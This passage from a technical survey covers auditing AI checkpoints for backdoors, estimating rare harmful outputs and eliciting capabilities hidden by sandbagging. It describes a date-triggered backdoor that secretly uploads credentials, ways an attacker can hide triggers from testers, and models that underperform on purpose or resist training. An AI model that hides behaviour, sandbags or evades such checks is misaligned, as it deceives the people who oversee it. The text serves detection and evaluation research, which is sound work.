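| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 altered | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Both auditors rarely flagged a clean checkpoint as altered. Astra found more of the altered checkpoints than Opus, but it never declared any checkpoint clean, so it can't be used to clear one. Opus did clear some checkpoints, but a third of those were altered. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes the threat in its summary as "detectable by frontier agents". This is true of most of the altered checkpoints in the study, but a single audit missed between a quarter and almost half of them.

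In an earlier trial with Claude Opus 5, the auditor found all seven altered neurons in one checkpoint, but an example in the instructions happened to name one of them. Zeng and colleagues disclose this and don't count the trial as a test of unaided discovery. In a second session, the auditor examined the unaltered version of the same model and mistook a normal pattern of activation for tampering. Readers of an audit report should therefore ask for the exact instructions and ask whether the auditor also examined clean models.

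The researchers also built an automatic detector, based partly on ideas from an AI model's analysis of altered checkpoints. It computes five statistics, such as whether some neuron's weights are unusually large compared with those of its neighbours, and combines them into a probability that someone has altered the checkpoint. They fitted it on 151 checkpoints and tested it on the other 66. It flagged 32 of the 35 altered checkpoints and 3 of the 31 clean ones.

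These samples are small, and with 3 false alarms in 31, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. The altered checkpoints are variations of one technique on the same three models, which appear in both the fitting data and the test data. The result may therefore be weak evidence about a different technique or a fourth model, and Zeng and colleagues list tests on other kinds of edit as future work.

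### How much an alarm means

A detector that catches 91% of altered checkpoints and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones sounds accurate, but what an alarm means depends on how common altered checkpoints are. Nobody knows the real figure. Suppose that one checkpoint in 1,000 on a public website is altered, and the site scans 100,000 of them:

- Of the 100 altered checkpoints, the detector flags about 91.
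- Of the 99,900 clean checkpoints, it flags about 9,670.

Only 91 of roughly 9,760 alarms are true, which is fewer than 1 in 100. Applying the same calculation to the audit results gives a true-alarm share of about 7% for Astra and about 3% for Opus. Astra's figure is very uncertain because it rests on a single false alarm among 103 clean checkpoints.

For half of the detector's alarms to be true, it could flag only about 1 clean checkpoint in 1,100. The researchers tested it on 31 clean checkpoints, but by the rule of three, showing that it meets this standard would take about 3,300 with no false alarms.

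The detector is more useful when there is already reason to suspect tampering. If an investigator puts the probability that a checkpoint was altered at 50%, for instance because someone broke into the server that stored it, an alarm raises that probability to 90%. A site that scans everything could still use the detector as a first filter and pass the tenth of checkpoints it flags to a slower, more careful method. This would help most if the second method made different mistakes from the first.

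Under the one-in-1,000 assumption, a clean result also lowers the chance that a checkpoint has been altered in this particular way to about 1 in 10,500. The checkpoint could still contain another kind of backdoor. Zeng and colleagues did not test their detector on BadMoE, an earlier attack they mention that uses experts to which the router rarely sends tokens.

Comparing a checkpoint with the original weights is more reliable than either the audits or the detector. Ordinary fine-tuning changes most of the weights a little, whereas this kind of backdoor changes a few of them a lot, so the altered neurons stand out. Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, as saying that reliable detection requires this comparison and that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe. The comparison works only if the tester has an original that nobody has tampered with. A digital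 signature can show who released a file and whether it has changed since, but if an employee alters a model before the company signs it, the signature will still be valid and outsiders will have no clean version to compare it with.

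## Searching for inputs that bring out rare behaviour

A tester who has no clean original to compare a checkpoint with can still search for inputs that trigger a hidden behaviour. Testers can improve on random sampling by widening the population of inputs to include conditions the model will meet in use. They can also steer the sampling towards the behaviour, then correct for the steering to estimate how common the behaviour is.

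### Varying what deployment varies

A benchmark usually gives the model a question alone. In use, the same question may be in any language, and it comes with a date, a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), a set of tools and perhaps hours of earlier work. Any of these can trigger rare behaviour.

Suppose a tester picks six years, ten languages, five sets of tools, four system prompts and three task lengths. These values form 3,600 combinations, which is a lot if each test is a long task. But ten tests are enough to include every value at least once, so they would catch a trigger that consists of one year or one language. If the trigger is a particular year together with a particular set of tools, the tester needs to cover every pair of values, which takes at least 60 tests.

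It also helps to run the same request several times, changing one condition at a time. The tester then doesn't have to know in advance what the hidden behaviour looks like. If an agent runs an extra command when only the date has changed, that is suspicious whatever the command does.

### A date trigger that 18 benchmarks missed

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that this kind of comparison would have exposed. They fine-tuned two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, as software agents that run commands on a computer. Every training conversation had a clean copy that gave the year as one from 2018 to 2025, and a poisoned copy that gave it as 2026. In the poisoned copy, the agent ran one extra command that uploaded the machine's environment variables (settings that often include passwords) to the attacker's storage. The agent's final reply was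 the same in both copies, so the models learned not to mention the upload.

The researchers tested six poisoned versions on 1,000 requests, each with an earlier date and again with a 2026 date. The versions ran the upload on at least 99.6% of requests with a 2026 date, without ever mentioning it, and on at most 0.6% with an earlier date. Anyone who repeated a single request with the date set to 2026 and read the commands would almost certainly have found the backdoor.

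The benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety. As a control, the researchers trained a model the same way on only the clean conversations. At the larger size, the control averaged 56.0 and the poisoned versions averaged between 55.4 and 56.1. Four of the benchmarks measure truthfulness, bias or needless refusals, and they didn't reliably distinguish the poisoned models from the control either. The poisoned 8B model did clearly worse than the control on one bias test, but the researchers had only one control run, so they couldn't rule out chance.

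| Method | What the tester needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 18 benchmarks | A way to run the model | Missed the backdoor |
| Monitor that checks each command before it runs | The commands | Caught every upload, with false alarms on 1.73% of legitimate commands |
| Sampling at high temperature | The model and a way to recognise the upload | Upload on 2–4% of ordinary requests; none in 12,000 control runs |
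| Comparison of weights | The base model and the training recipe | Poisoned weights had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as the control's |

The monitor had a perfect record in Pallakonda and colleagues' study, but every upload used the same command, so the results don't show how well it would perform against a variety of attacks.

Temperature controls how often a language model picks something other than the most likely next token. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely one. At 2.0, the model occasionally outputs the hidden command without its trigger. The researchers recognised the command because they had planted it. A tester who hadn't planted it would need another way to tell a bad command from a good one, which the researchers have not tested.

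Even at temperature 0, five of the six poisoned versions ran the upload between two and six times in 1,000 ordinary requests. So random testing could have found it too, if someone had read all the commands. The benchmarks mostly measured whether the answers were right, and the upload didn't change them.

If an attacker uses too many poisoned examples relative to clean ones, the backdoored model is more likely to perform the upload on ordinary requests. In 161 further training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, only 7 of the 27 models with a working backdoor kept the upload to 2% or less of ordinary requests, compared with 31 of the 36 other models with a working backdoor.

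### Importance sampling

Sometimes the tester knows what behaviour to look for and wants its probability. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave the problem a general form. For a model $M$, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and a yes-or-no property $C$ of the output, the task is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[C(M(x)) = 1]$$

when this probability is too small for random sampling.

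Importance sampling draws from a different population, in which the event is common, and gives each sample a weight that makes up for the change. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of $x$ in the population of interest, $q(x)$ its probability in the new one, and $h(x)$ equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. With $k$ samples from the new population, the estimate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

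In the example network, $h_3$ fires on 0.5% of the input square. A tester could draw samples only from the small square where both inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. This smaller square has 1% of the area, so each point in it is 100 times as likely to be drawn as before, and each sample gets a weight of 0.01 to correct for this. About half of the samples make $h_3$ fire, so the estimate is about $0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.005$, the true value. With 100 samples, the typical error is about a tenth of the true value. Direct sampling needs almost 20,000 samples to be as accurate.

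The new population must include every input on which the event can happen. If the tester draws from the even smaller square between 0.95 and 1, every sample triggers the event and has a weight of 0.0025. The estimate is then 0.0025, half the true value, and the tester can't detect the mistake from the samples because they all give the same result.

A language model's answers can also vary by chance, so the same prompt can produce many different ones. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five models 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When it answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A test that records one answer per prompt therefore misses nearly all the questions that can produce a harmful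 answer.

To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, they build an unsafe version of the model. They compare the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, find the direction in which the two differ, and partly remove it while the model runs, so that the model refuses less often. They then sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each by how likely the original model is to write it, relative to the unsafe version. A hit that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write counts as a thousandth of a hit.

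Too much steering makes the estimate worse, because the unsafe version mostly writes answers that the original almost never would, and a few samples with large weights largely determine the result. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models, or let the unsafe one write only the first few tokens. They choose the settings automatically, using a tenth of the questions. The method could estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$ from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

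They also found that harmless rewording can change the risk enormously. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to a question about the "best way to spread xenophobic attitudes" was about one in 10 million. With the wording "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", it was 28%. A very low estimate for one prompt is therefore poor evidence about the risk from a slightly different one.

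For this reason, they also predict the worst case among prompts that nobody has tested. If a share $F(\tau)$ of prompts has a risk of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

If one prompt in 1,000 has a risk above 10%, a random sample of 5,000 new prompts has a 99.3% chance of including at least one such prompt. The predictions were accurate in the experiment, but the test was easy. The 25 rewordings of each question were split at random between the data for making the predictions and the data for checking them, so the "new" prompts were mostly rewordings of questions already used to make the predictions.

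Importance sampling requires a new population to sample from, in which the rare behaviour is more common. *SCARCE* (2026) points out that this population has to suit the particular problem, and Wu and Hilton note that finding one is at least as hard as finding an input that causes the behaviour. For example, steering a model towards harmful answers makes an ordinary failure more common, but it wouldn't reveal a backdoor triggered by a date that isn't in the prompt.

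### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting approaches a rare event in stages. It needs a score $s(x)$ that rises as an input gets closer to causing the event, and a series of thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$, the last of which is the event itself. The probability is then a product:

$$\Pr(s \ge L_K) = \Pr(s \ge L_1) \times \Pr(s \ge L_2 \mid s \ge L_1) \times \cdots \times \Pr(s \ge L_K \mid s \ge L_{K-1})$$

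With five levels of 0.1 each, this gives $10^{-5}$. A probability of 0.1 is easy to measure, so a common procedure works like this:

1. Run 1,000 random inputs and keep the 100 with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the first threshold.
2. Make small random changes to these 100 inputs and accept a changed input only if its score is still above the threshold, until there are 1,000 inputs again. The rules for accepting changes must also preserve the relative probabilities of the inputs.
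3. Keep the best 100 of the new set, raise the threshold, and repeat until at least a tenth of the inputs cause the event.

Five levels take about 4,600 runs. The same number of direct samples would most likely contain no example of a one-in-100,000 event.

For $h_3$ in the example network, the natural score is $x_1 + x_2$. One input in ten has a sum above 1.553, and one in ten of those has a sum above 1.859. Half of the inputs above 1.859 also exceed 1.9 and make $h_3$ fire. The probability that $h_3$ fires is therefore $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.005$.

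*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this to models accessible only through prompts and answers. Its method, RARETRAP, turns 200 random numbers into a 40-token string, so that a small change to the numbers gives a similar prompt. One of its scores is answer length, and the event is an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and 8,118 before reaching 20,000. In the last set, 33.5% of the prompts caused the event, so the estimated probability was $0.1^3 \times 0.335$, or about 1 in 3,000, after 3,700 prompts. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate was 1.3% after 1,900 prompts.

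These figures apply to strings of random tokens, not to what people type. The strings come from a second model's vocabulary, and the estimate depends heavily on which model is used. For one Nemotron model, the estimate was 55% with strings from its own vocabulary and 0.9% with strings from a small Qwen model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions rather than as failure rates in use.

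Splitting can also work on unfinished answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) leaves the original model unchanged and allocates more of the samples to openings that look likely to lead to the event.

### Extrapolating from internal activations

Both methods fail if the search never reaches an input that causes the event. Activation extrapolation doesn't need such an input. The tester records activations on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how much of its probability lies in the region where the event would happen.

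The simplest version fits a bell curve. If the inputs to the example network are spread evenly over the square, $x_1 + x_2$ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.41. This bell curve puts 1.4% of inputs above 1.9, nearly three times the true figure, and 0.35% above 2.1, although no input can reach that value. If $h_3$ had a bias of −2.1, it would be dead, but the extrapolation would still predict that it fires.

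Wu and Hilton tried fitting a bell curve and found it barely better than a constant guess. Their better method splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines them. In the example, a tester could record 100 pairs of inputs and combine every $x_1$ with every $x_2$. The resulting 10,000 combinations will almost always include some that exceed 1.9, even if none of the original pairs did.

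This works only if the two parts are independent. If $x_2$ were always $1 - x_1$, the sum would always be 1 and $h_3$ would never fire, but the recombined inputs would still give an estimated rate of 0.5%. Wu and Hilton choose uncorrelated parts, which rules out simple cases like this one but not every kind of dependence.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, combine extrapolation with splitting. They fit a distribution to the activations just before the model chooses its next token, and then move through it level by level. If $z_j$ is the number that the model gives to token $j$ (the token with the highest number wins), the score for a rare token $t$ is

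$$s = z_t - \max_{j \neq t} z_j$$

The event happens when this margin reaches zero.

On small models, the recombination method tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's own method was closer to the true values on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. Importance sampling over the input text often found no examples and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton ranked importance sampling above extrapolation on the same test data, but they first corrected every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't know.

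If missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm, a method whose estimates tend to be too high may be the better choice. Whichever method is used, the calculation may count activations that no actual text can produce. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence and explicitly not as a safety certificate.

### Which estimates direct sampling has confirmed

A method for estimating tiny probabilities is hard to check because checking it requires the huge number of samples the method is meant to avoid.

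| Study | What varies at random | Direct samples used as a check | Range of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Input text; networks of 1 to 4 layers | 4.3 billion per input distribution | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| Parulekar and Liu | The same | The same | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| Angell and colleagues | Answer to a fixed prompt | 10,000 per prompt | Down to about $10^{-4}$ |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts made of random tokens | Direct sampling in four settings | Those four settings; smallest estimate in the study $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$ |

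The checks are weakest for the smallest probabilities. At a probability of $10^{-9}$, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four examples, so the value treated as true has a typical error of 48%. With 10,000 answers, a harmful answer of probability $10^{-4}$ fails to appear 37% of the time, and Angell and colleagues left out the questions for which direct sampling had found nothing. They also report an estimate of $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for one question, which is far too small for them to verify. They did confirm that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

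These four studies used direct sampling to check estimates below $10^{-4}$ only in networks with at most four layers and only for the choice of a single token. A report that gives a large model's failure rate as one in a billion therefore relies on a method that nobody has tested at that scale.

### Triggers that work all or nothing

Splitting needs a score that rises as the event gets closer, and importance sampling needs a similar hint about where to draw samples. An all-or-nothing trigger may provide neither, in which case an almost correct input looks the same as a completely wrong one.

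The trigger in the example network is gradual, because the sum inside $h_3$ rises steadily towards the corner. A tester who can read that sum will find the corner quickly. On ordinary inputs, however, the output $y$ is highest near (1, 0), so a tester who sees only $y$ and searches for high outputs will go to the wrong corner unless a random input happens to land in the right one.

Now suppose that the inputs are whole thousandths, such as 0.417, and that an attacker replaces $h_3$ with a neuron $g$ that responds to a single pair of values:

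$$d = |x_1 - 0.417| + |x_2 - 0.283|, \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 1000\,d), \quad y = x_1 - x_2 + 4g$$

ReLU neurons can compute $d$, since $|z| = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. At (0.417, 0.283), $g$ is 1 and the output is about 4.1. At every other input, including the neighbouring (0.418, 0.283), $g$ is 0 and the output is correct. A black-box tester sees the same score for every input where $g$ is 0, so there is no best tenth to keep. The tester can only try the roughly one million possible inputs one by one, which takes about half a million tries on average.

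A white-box tester has a much easier job, because the sum inside $g$ rises gradually as the input approaches the trigger, while the output changes only at the trigger. The sum is −299 at (0.5, 0.5) and reaches 0 next to the trigger. Splitting with this sum as the score needs about six levels, or 5,500 runs. The tester also has a reason to try $g$, because it will be on the list of silent neurons.

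An attacker can also remove the internal hint by making the network scramble its input before checking it, as a well-designed login system does with passwords. A guess with one wrong letter then produces a result as different from the correct one as any other wrong guess, so no layer gives a useful score. Wu and Hilton make a related point about SHA-256, a standard scrambling function. Finding an input that gives a chosen result is infeasible, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that result by treating the output as random. Extrapolation can therefore succeed where search fails. But the estimate is the probability that a random input hits the trigger, so it doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who already knows the trigger and intends to use it.

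Flat scores also occur without an attacker. In one RARETRAP run on Qwen3-14B, the first two thresholds were both 275 tokens because too many answers had the same length. If a threshold doesn't rise, the true probability for that level is 1, so counting it as 0.1 makes the final estimate ten times too low. Eshra and colleagues give no estimate for that run and say their method doesn't yet correct for ties.

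Backdoors learned in training may seldom stay completely silent without their trigger. The SilentCall models leaked their hidden command on some ordinary requests, and more often at high temperature, so a tester could find evidence of the backdoor without knowing the trigger. But an attacker can reduce these leaks with a second round of training that penalises uploads without the trigger. At a temperature of 1.2, this lowered the smaller model's leak rate on ordinary requests from 1.28% to 0.66%.

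If there is no score to follow, a tester can still make the trigger less rare by widening the test distribution. For a model that behaves well only when it seems to be in training, Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input at least some probability. This can work with few tests when the trigger is a date. If the trigger is the year 2026 and each test uses a random year from 2018 to 2030, 38 tests have a 95% chance of including it at least once. A passphrase of four random words from a list of 10,000 has $10^{16}$ possibilities, so a broader distribution is no practical help in finding it.

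## Finding capabilities that ordinary prompting leaves unused

Testers won't find a passphrase of four random words by varying the inputs. But if the passphrase unlocks an ability rather than an attack, they may not need it, because elicitation, such as a little further training, can often bring out the ability without the passphrase.

### Two explanations for a low score

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the test didn't bring it out. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers to typical inputs for the task, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would produce good answers. Asking for a translation in the style of a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French-English dictionary is not, because the dictionary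 supplies the ability. Under this definition of possession, it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, since an untried prompt might work.

A search for silent neurons can miss an unused capability. Suppose someone adds a final step to the example network that multiplies its output by 0.01. At (0.9, 0.2) the network then gives 0.007 instead of 0.7. A tester who uses inputs of at most 0.9 and allows an error of 0.05 will mark about nine in ten answers wrong. Yet $h_1$ and $h_2$ fire on every positive input, and the network still computes the correct difference before shrinking it, so changing one number would restore the ability.

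Real models may underperform by accident. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Underperformance may also be deliberate, which researchers call sandbagging. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) uses the term both for underperformance that a developer arranges, for instance to avoid regulation, and for underperformance that the model itself initiates.

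### The elicitation ladder

Testers usually start with the cheapest method and move on to those that need more access.

| Method | Access needed | What a gain shows | What no gain leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompts and worked examples | Inputs and outputs | The model has the ability, unless the prompt supplied it | Another prompt may work |
| More attempts and tools | Inputs and outputs, and more computing power | The model can do the task with that much help | More attempts or better tools may succeed |
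| Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations | Permission to train, and correct answers to copy | The model can do the task after very little training | The demonstrations may be too poor or too unlike the task |
| Reinforcement learning | Permission to train, and a way to score answers | The model can improve from its own attempts | It may never have produced a good answer to reward |
| Noise in the weights | Permission to alter the weights | Something in the model was holding the score down | The noise may damage the ability too |

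*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods of recovering abilities that researchers had hidden behind a password. Many methods worked on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and combining them helped. Programming ability was harder to recover, and when the researchers had hidden it more thoroughly, only training worked, either on the task or on answering requests that the model would normally refuse.

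More attempts can turn a rare success into a likely one. A model that solves a task 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. This helps only if someone can recognise the right answer, for instance by running the code the model wrote. Even ten random guesses at a four-option question will include the right answer 94% of the time. In mid-2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that raising the usual caps on computing power changes how capable AI agents appear. A test report should therefore state the cap used.

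On multiple-choice tests, a score can also be suspiciously low. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option questions gets about 25 right, and has less than one chance in 1,000 of getting 10 or fewer. A score that low suggests the person knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that psychologists use this principle to detect people who fake memory problems. But small language models told to underperform favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers. A model that always picks the first option scores about 25%, the same as one that knows nothing.

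Developers often prompt a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that this is convenient because the same model can be used for many tests. Fine-tuning a model separately for each dangerous task takes more work but can reveal abilities that prompting misses.

### Recovering abilities that researchers hid

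To check an elicitation method, researchers need a model that has an ability but doesn't show it. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models in 2024 by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They measured the models' true ability with the password, then tried to recover that ability without it.

On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, even when each had its own password.

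When the locked models were fine-tuned on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, they did better than Llama 7B but often stayed well below their true level, however many demonstrations they received. Testers who rely on fine-tuning may therefore underestimate a model that is better at a task than whoever writes the demonstrations.

When testers can recognise a good answer but nobody can write good demonstrations, they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues generated 640 answers per round, trained the model on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the programming ability but worked less well for mathematics, where the locked model almost never gave a right answer. If one answer in 10,000 is right, a round of 640 has only a 6% chance of containing one, and even then the model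 trains on it together with 63 wrong answers.

A model can also learn to avoid giving good answers during reinforcement learning. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that such models could resist this training, but that fine-tuning on examples quickly recovered their abilities.

The 2026 study *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* deals with a model more capable than its supervisors. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*, one team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers up to 90% of the time. The other team had to recover the model's ability with GPT-4o-mini or the even weaker Llama 3.1-8B as supervisor. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reliably recovered it. But MATS, a research training programme,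 adds in a summary that this works only if the model can't tell training from deployment. Otherwise the model can do well in training and still underperform afterwards.

Hidden abilities may also be harder to recover when researchers add the lock before fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues trained some very small networks with the lock from the beginning, and these needed two to four times as much data to unlock as networks that acquired it through fine-tuning.

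### Adding noise to the weights

Tice and colleagues tried a method that needs no demonstrations. Random changes to the weights should make an ordinary model worse. In a sandbagging model, they may disrupt whatever is holding the score down before they damage the ability itself. The researchers added noise at 100 strengths, repeated this with five different sets of random numbers, and calculated the improvement ratio

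$$\phi = \frac{m}{b}$$

where $b$ is the score without noise and $m$ is the best score with it.

The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for ordinary models, and between 1.18 and 10.3 for models that the researchers had told or trained to underperform. A classifier that used only this ratio was right 96.2% of the time on models left out of its training data. Even ordinary models often score above 1 because $m$ is the best of up to 500 results, so some of the improvement is luck.

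Mistral Large solved only 20 of 30 mathematics problems when it was given a note implying that a good score would prevent its release. Two versions of the model altered with noise solved all 30. Luck can't easily explain those perfect scores, because a model with a two in three chance on each problem would get one about once in 190,000 runs. Mistral Large was the researchers' only example of a model that underperformed without instructions or special training to do so.

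The method did much worse in later tests at AISI. On tasks where two sandbagging models underperformed, the average ratio was 1.09, compared with 1.04 on tasks where models performed well. A ratio of 1.09 would be normal for an honest model in the study by Tice and colleagues. One reason may be that the starting score limits the ratio. A model that starts at 60% can't have a ratio above 1.67. The ratio of 10.3 was possible only because that model started below 10%, which is already suspicious on four-option questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

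Researchers have since tried less random changes. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) alters groups of attention heads. It notes that earlier work focused on the outward behaviour of sandbagging models and on recovering their abilities.

### Blind audits

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew which models had hidden capabilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by AISI, tested whether auditors could identify such models without being told. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to decide which were underperforming and on which tasks.

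Cedar and Oak were 70-billion-parameter models that imitated a much weaker one unless a password was present. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak did so only on hacking challenges. The other three models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, had no hidden capabilities. The red team made Baobab overuse double negatives and Maple sometimes switch language while reasoning, in order to provoke false alarms. Yew was a copy of a weak model with extra layers that only made it look bigger.

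| Stage | Auditors' time | Sandbagging models caught | Honest models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with five simpler models | 40 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Final game, without training | 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 (Oak) | 3 of 3 |
| Final game, with training | 80 person-hours | 1 of 2 (Cedar) | 2 of 3 |

Without training, the blue team got four of the five models wrong and named Cedar as the only one it would deploy. It relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Many prompts, including unrelated text such as Bible verses, improved the honest models as much as the sandbagging ones. The team also expected more of Yew because of its apparent size, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate. Readings of internal activations suggested that Cedar was sandbagging, but the team didn't trust them enough.

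Once the auditors could train the models, they used a single demonstration per task. They identified Cedar because its scores rose sharply. They missed Oak because they had no time to set up training on the hacking challenges, and training on other tasks didn't help. This is a reason not to rely on the transfer that Greenblatt and colleagues saw between areas of mathematics. A later check showed that one hacking demonstration would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points, probably enough for the auditors to identify it.

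The study, including its trial, covered ten models and one team of auditors, which is too few to estimate a detection rate. The rules also rewarded overconfidence, because a win required at least 90% certainty about each sandbagging model. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes ten detection methods, including those tried after the game. Taylor and colleagues found no strong evidence that the later methods would have changed the result.

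### Revealing an ability or teaching it

A model may also improve after fine-tuning because the training taught it the ability, which even a single demonstration can do. In the AISI study, most models scored close to 100% at noughts and crosses after training on one game. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model only had to repeat the moves it had seen.

Using few demonstrations is therefore a sensible precaution but not enough by itself. A tester can also give the same training to a comparison model known to lack the ability. If that model improves just as much, the gain is not evidence that the first model had a hidden ability. The blue team's comparison model, which was weak but trustworthy, gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks from one demonstration, which made the auditors less confident in the method.

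Oak's results show how hard it can be to interpret these tests. Training raised Oak's score on the 78-challenge hacking test by 35 points, or about 27 challenges, but the password raised it by only 13 points, or about 10 challenges. The lock alone can't explain the other 17. The demonstration may have taught Oak something, or brought out an ability that the password didn't. Some of the gain may also be luck, because the method trains for many rounds and keeps the round with the best test score.

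Baobab, which was not sandbagging, gained 10 points on a science exam. An auditor who treated every 10-point gain as sandbagging would correctly flag Oak but wrongly flag Baobab. A threshold of 20 points would separate the two, but only because training raised Oak's score by much more than the 13 points that the password did. If training had raised it by only 13 points, Oak would have looked much like Baobab.

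How quickly a network learns a task tells us more about whether it already had the capability than its final score does. In the altered example network, one demonstration that the answer for (0.9, 0.2) is 0.7 is enough to correct the factor of 0.01. If the same two neurons had random weights, training would have to set eight numbers (six weights and two biases), and one demonstration couldn't determine them all.

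Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure this difference in bits. Let $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ be the model's loss on example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ the average loss of the finished model on new examples. The excess description length is

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

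EDL adds up how much higher the model's loss was at each training step than at the end. Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, a loss of 2 bits per question, and both finish at 0.2 bits. If one reaches 0.2 bits after a single example, its EDL is 1.8 bits. If the other improves steadily over 1,000 examples, its EDL is about 900 bits. The two models had the same scores before and after training, but the first probably had the ability already.

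*Bits That Count* tested this idea by controlling whether a model already had the relevant knowledge. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measured the number of trained parameters instead, and found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

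Fast learning does not prove that a model had a hidden ability. Donoway and colleagues note that one example can teach a simple rule, and that models often improve quickly at first because they are learning the answer format.

Whether training revealed a skill or taught it matters most to an auditor who wants to accuse someone of hiding an ability. It matters less when deciding whether to release a model's weights, because if one demonstration is enough to produce a dangerous skill, anyone with the weights can repeat that training. Taylor and colleagues also found sandbagging easier to remove than to detect, so for now they recommend that developers fine-tune a model on the task they are testing.

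## Scanning weights and internal activations for hidden behaviour

Elicitation works only if the assessor tries the right task, and the auditors who missed Oak never trained it on the hacking challenges. An assessor can also scan the weights, or the activations on some inputs, for traces that hidden behaviour tends to leave, without starting from a task. The traces they can look for depend on what they have besides the weights.

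| What the assessor has | Method | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and clean inputs | Reconstructing the trigger | The trigger is a much smaller change than any other with the same effect |
| Weights alone | Making the model leak its trigger | The model memorised the poisoned training examples |
| Weights and a collection of known clean and altered models | Trained classifier | The backdoor resembles those in the collection |
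| Weights and a trusted earlier version | Comparison | The earlier version doesn't have the hidden behaviour |
| Weights and the inputs that arrive in use | Probe on activations | The hidden behaviour shifts the activations in a direction the assessor can find in advance |

### Reconstructing a trigger from clean inputs

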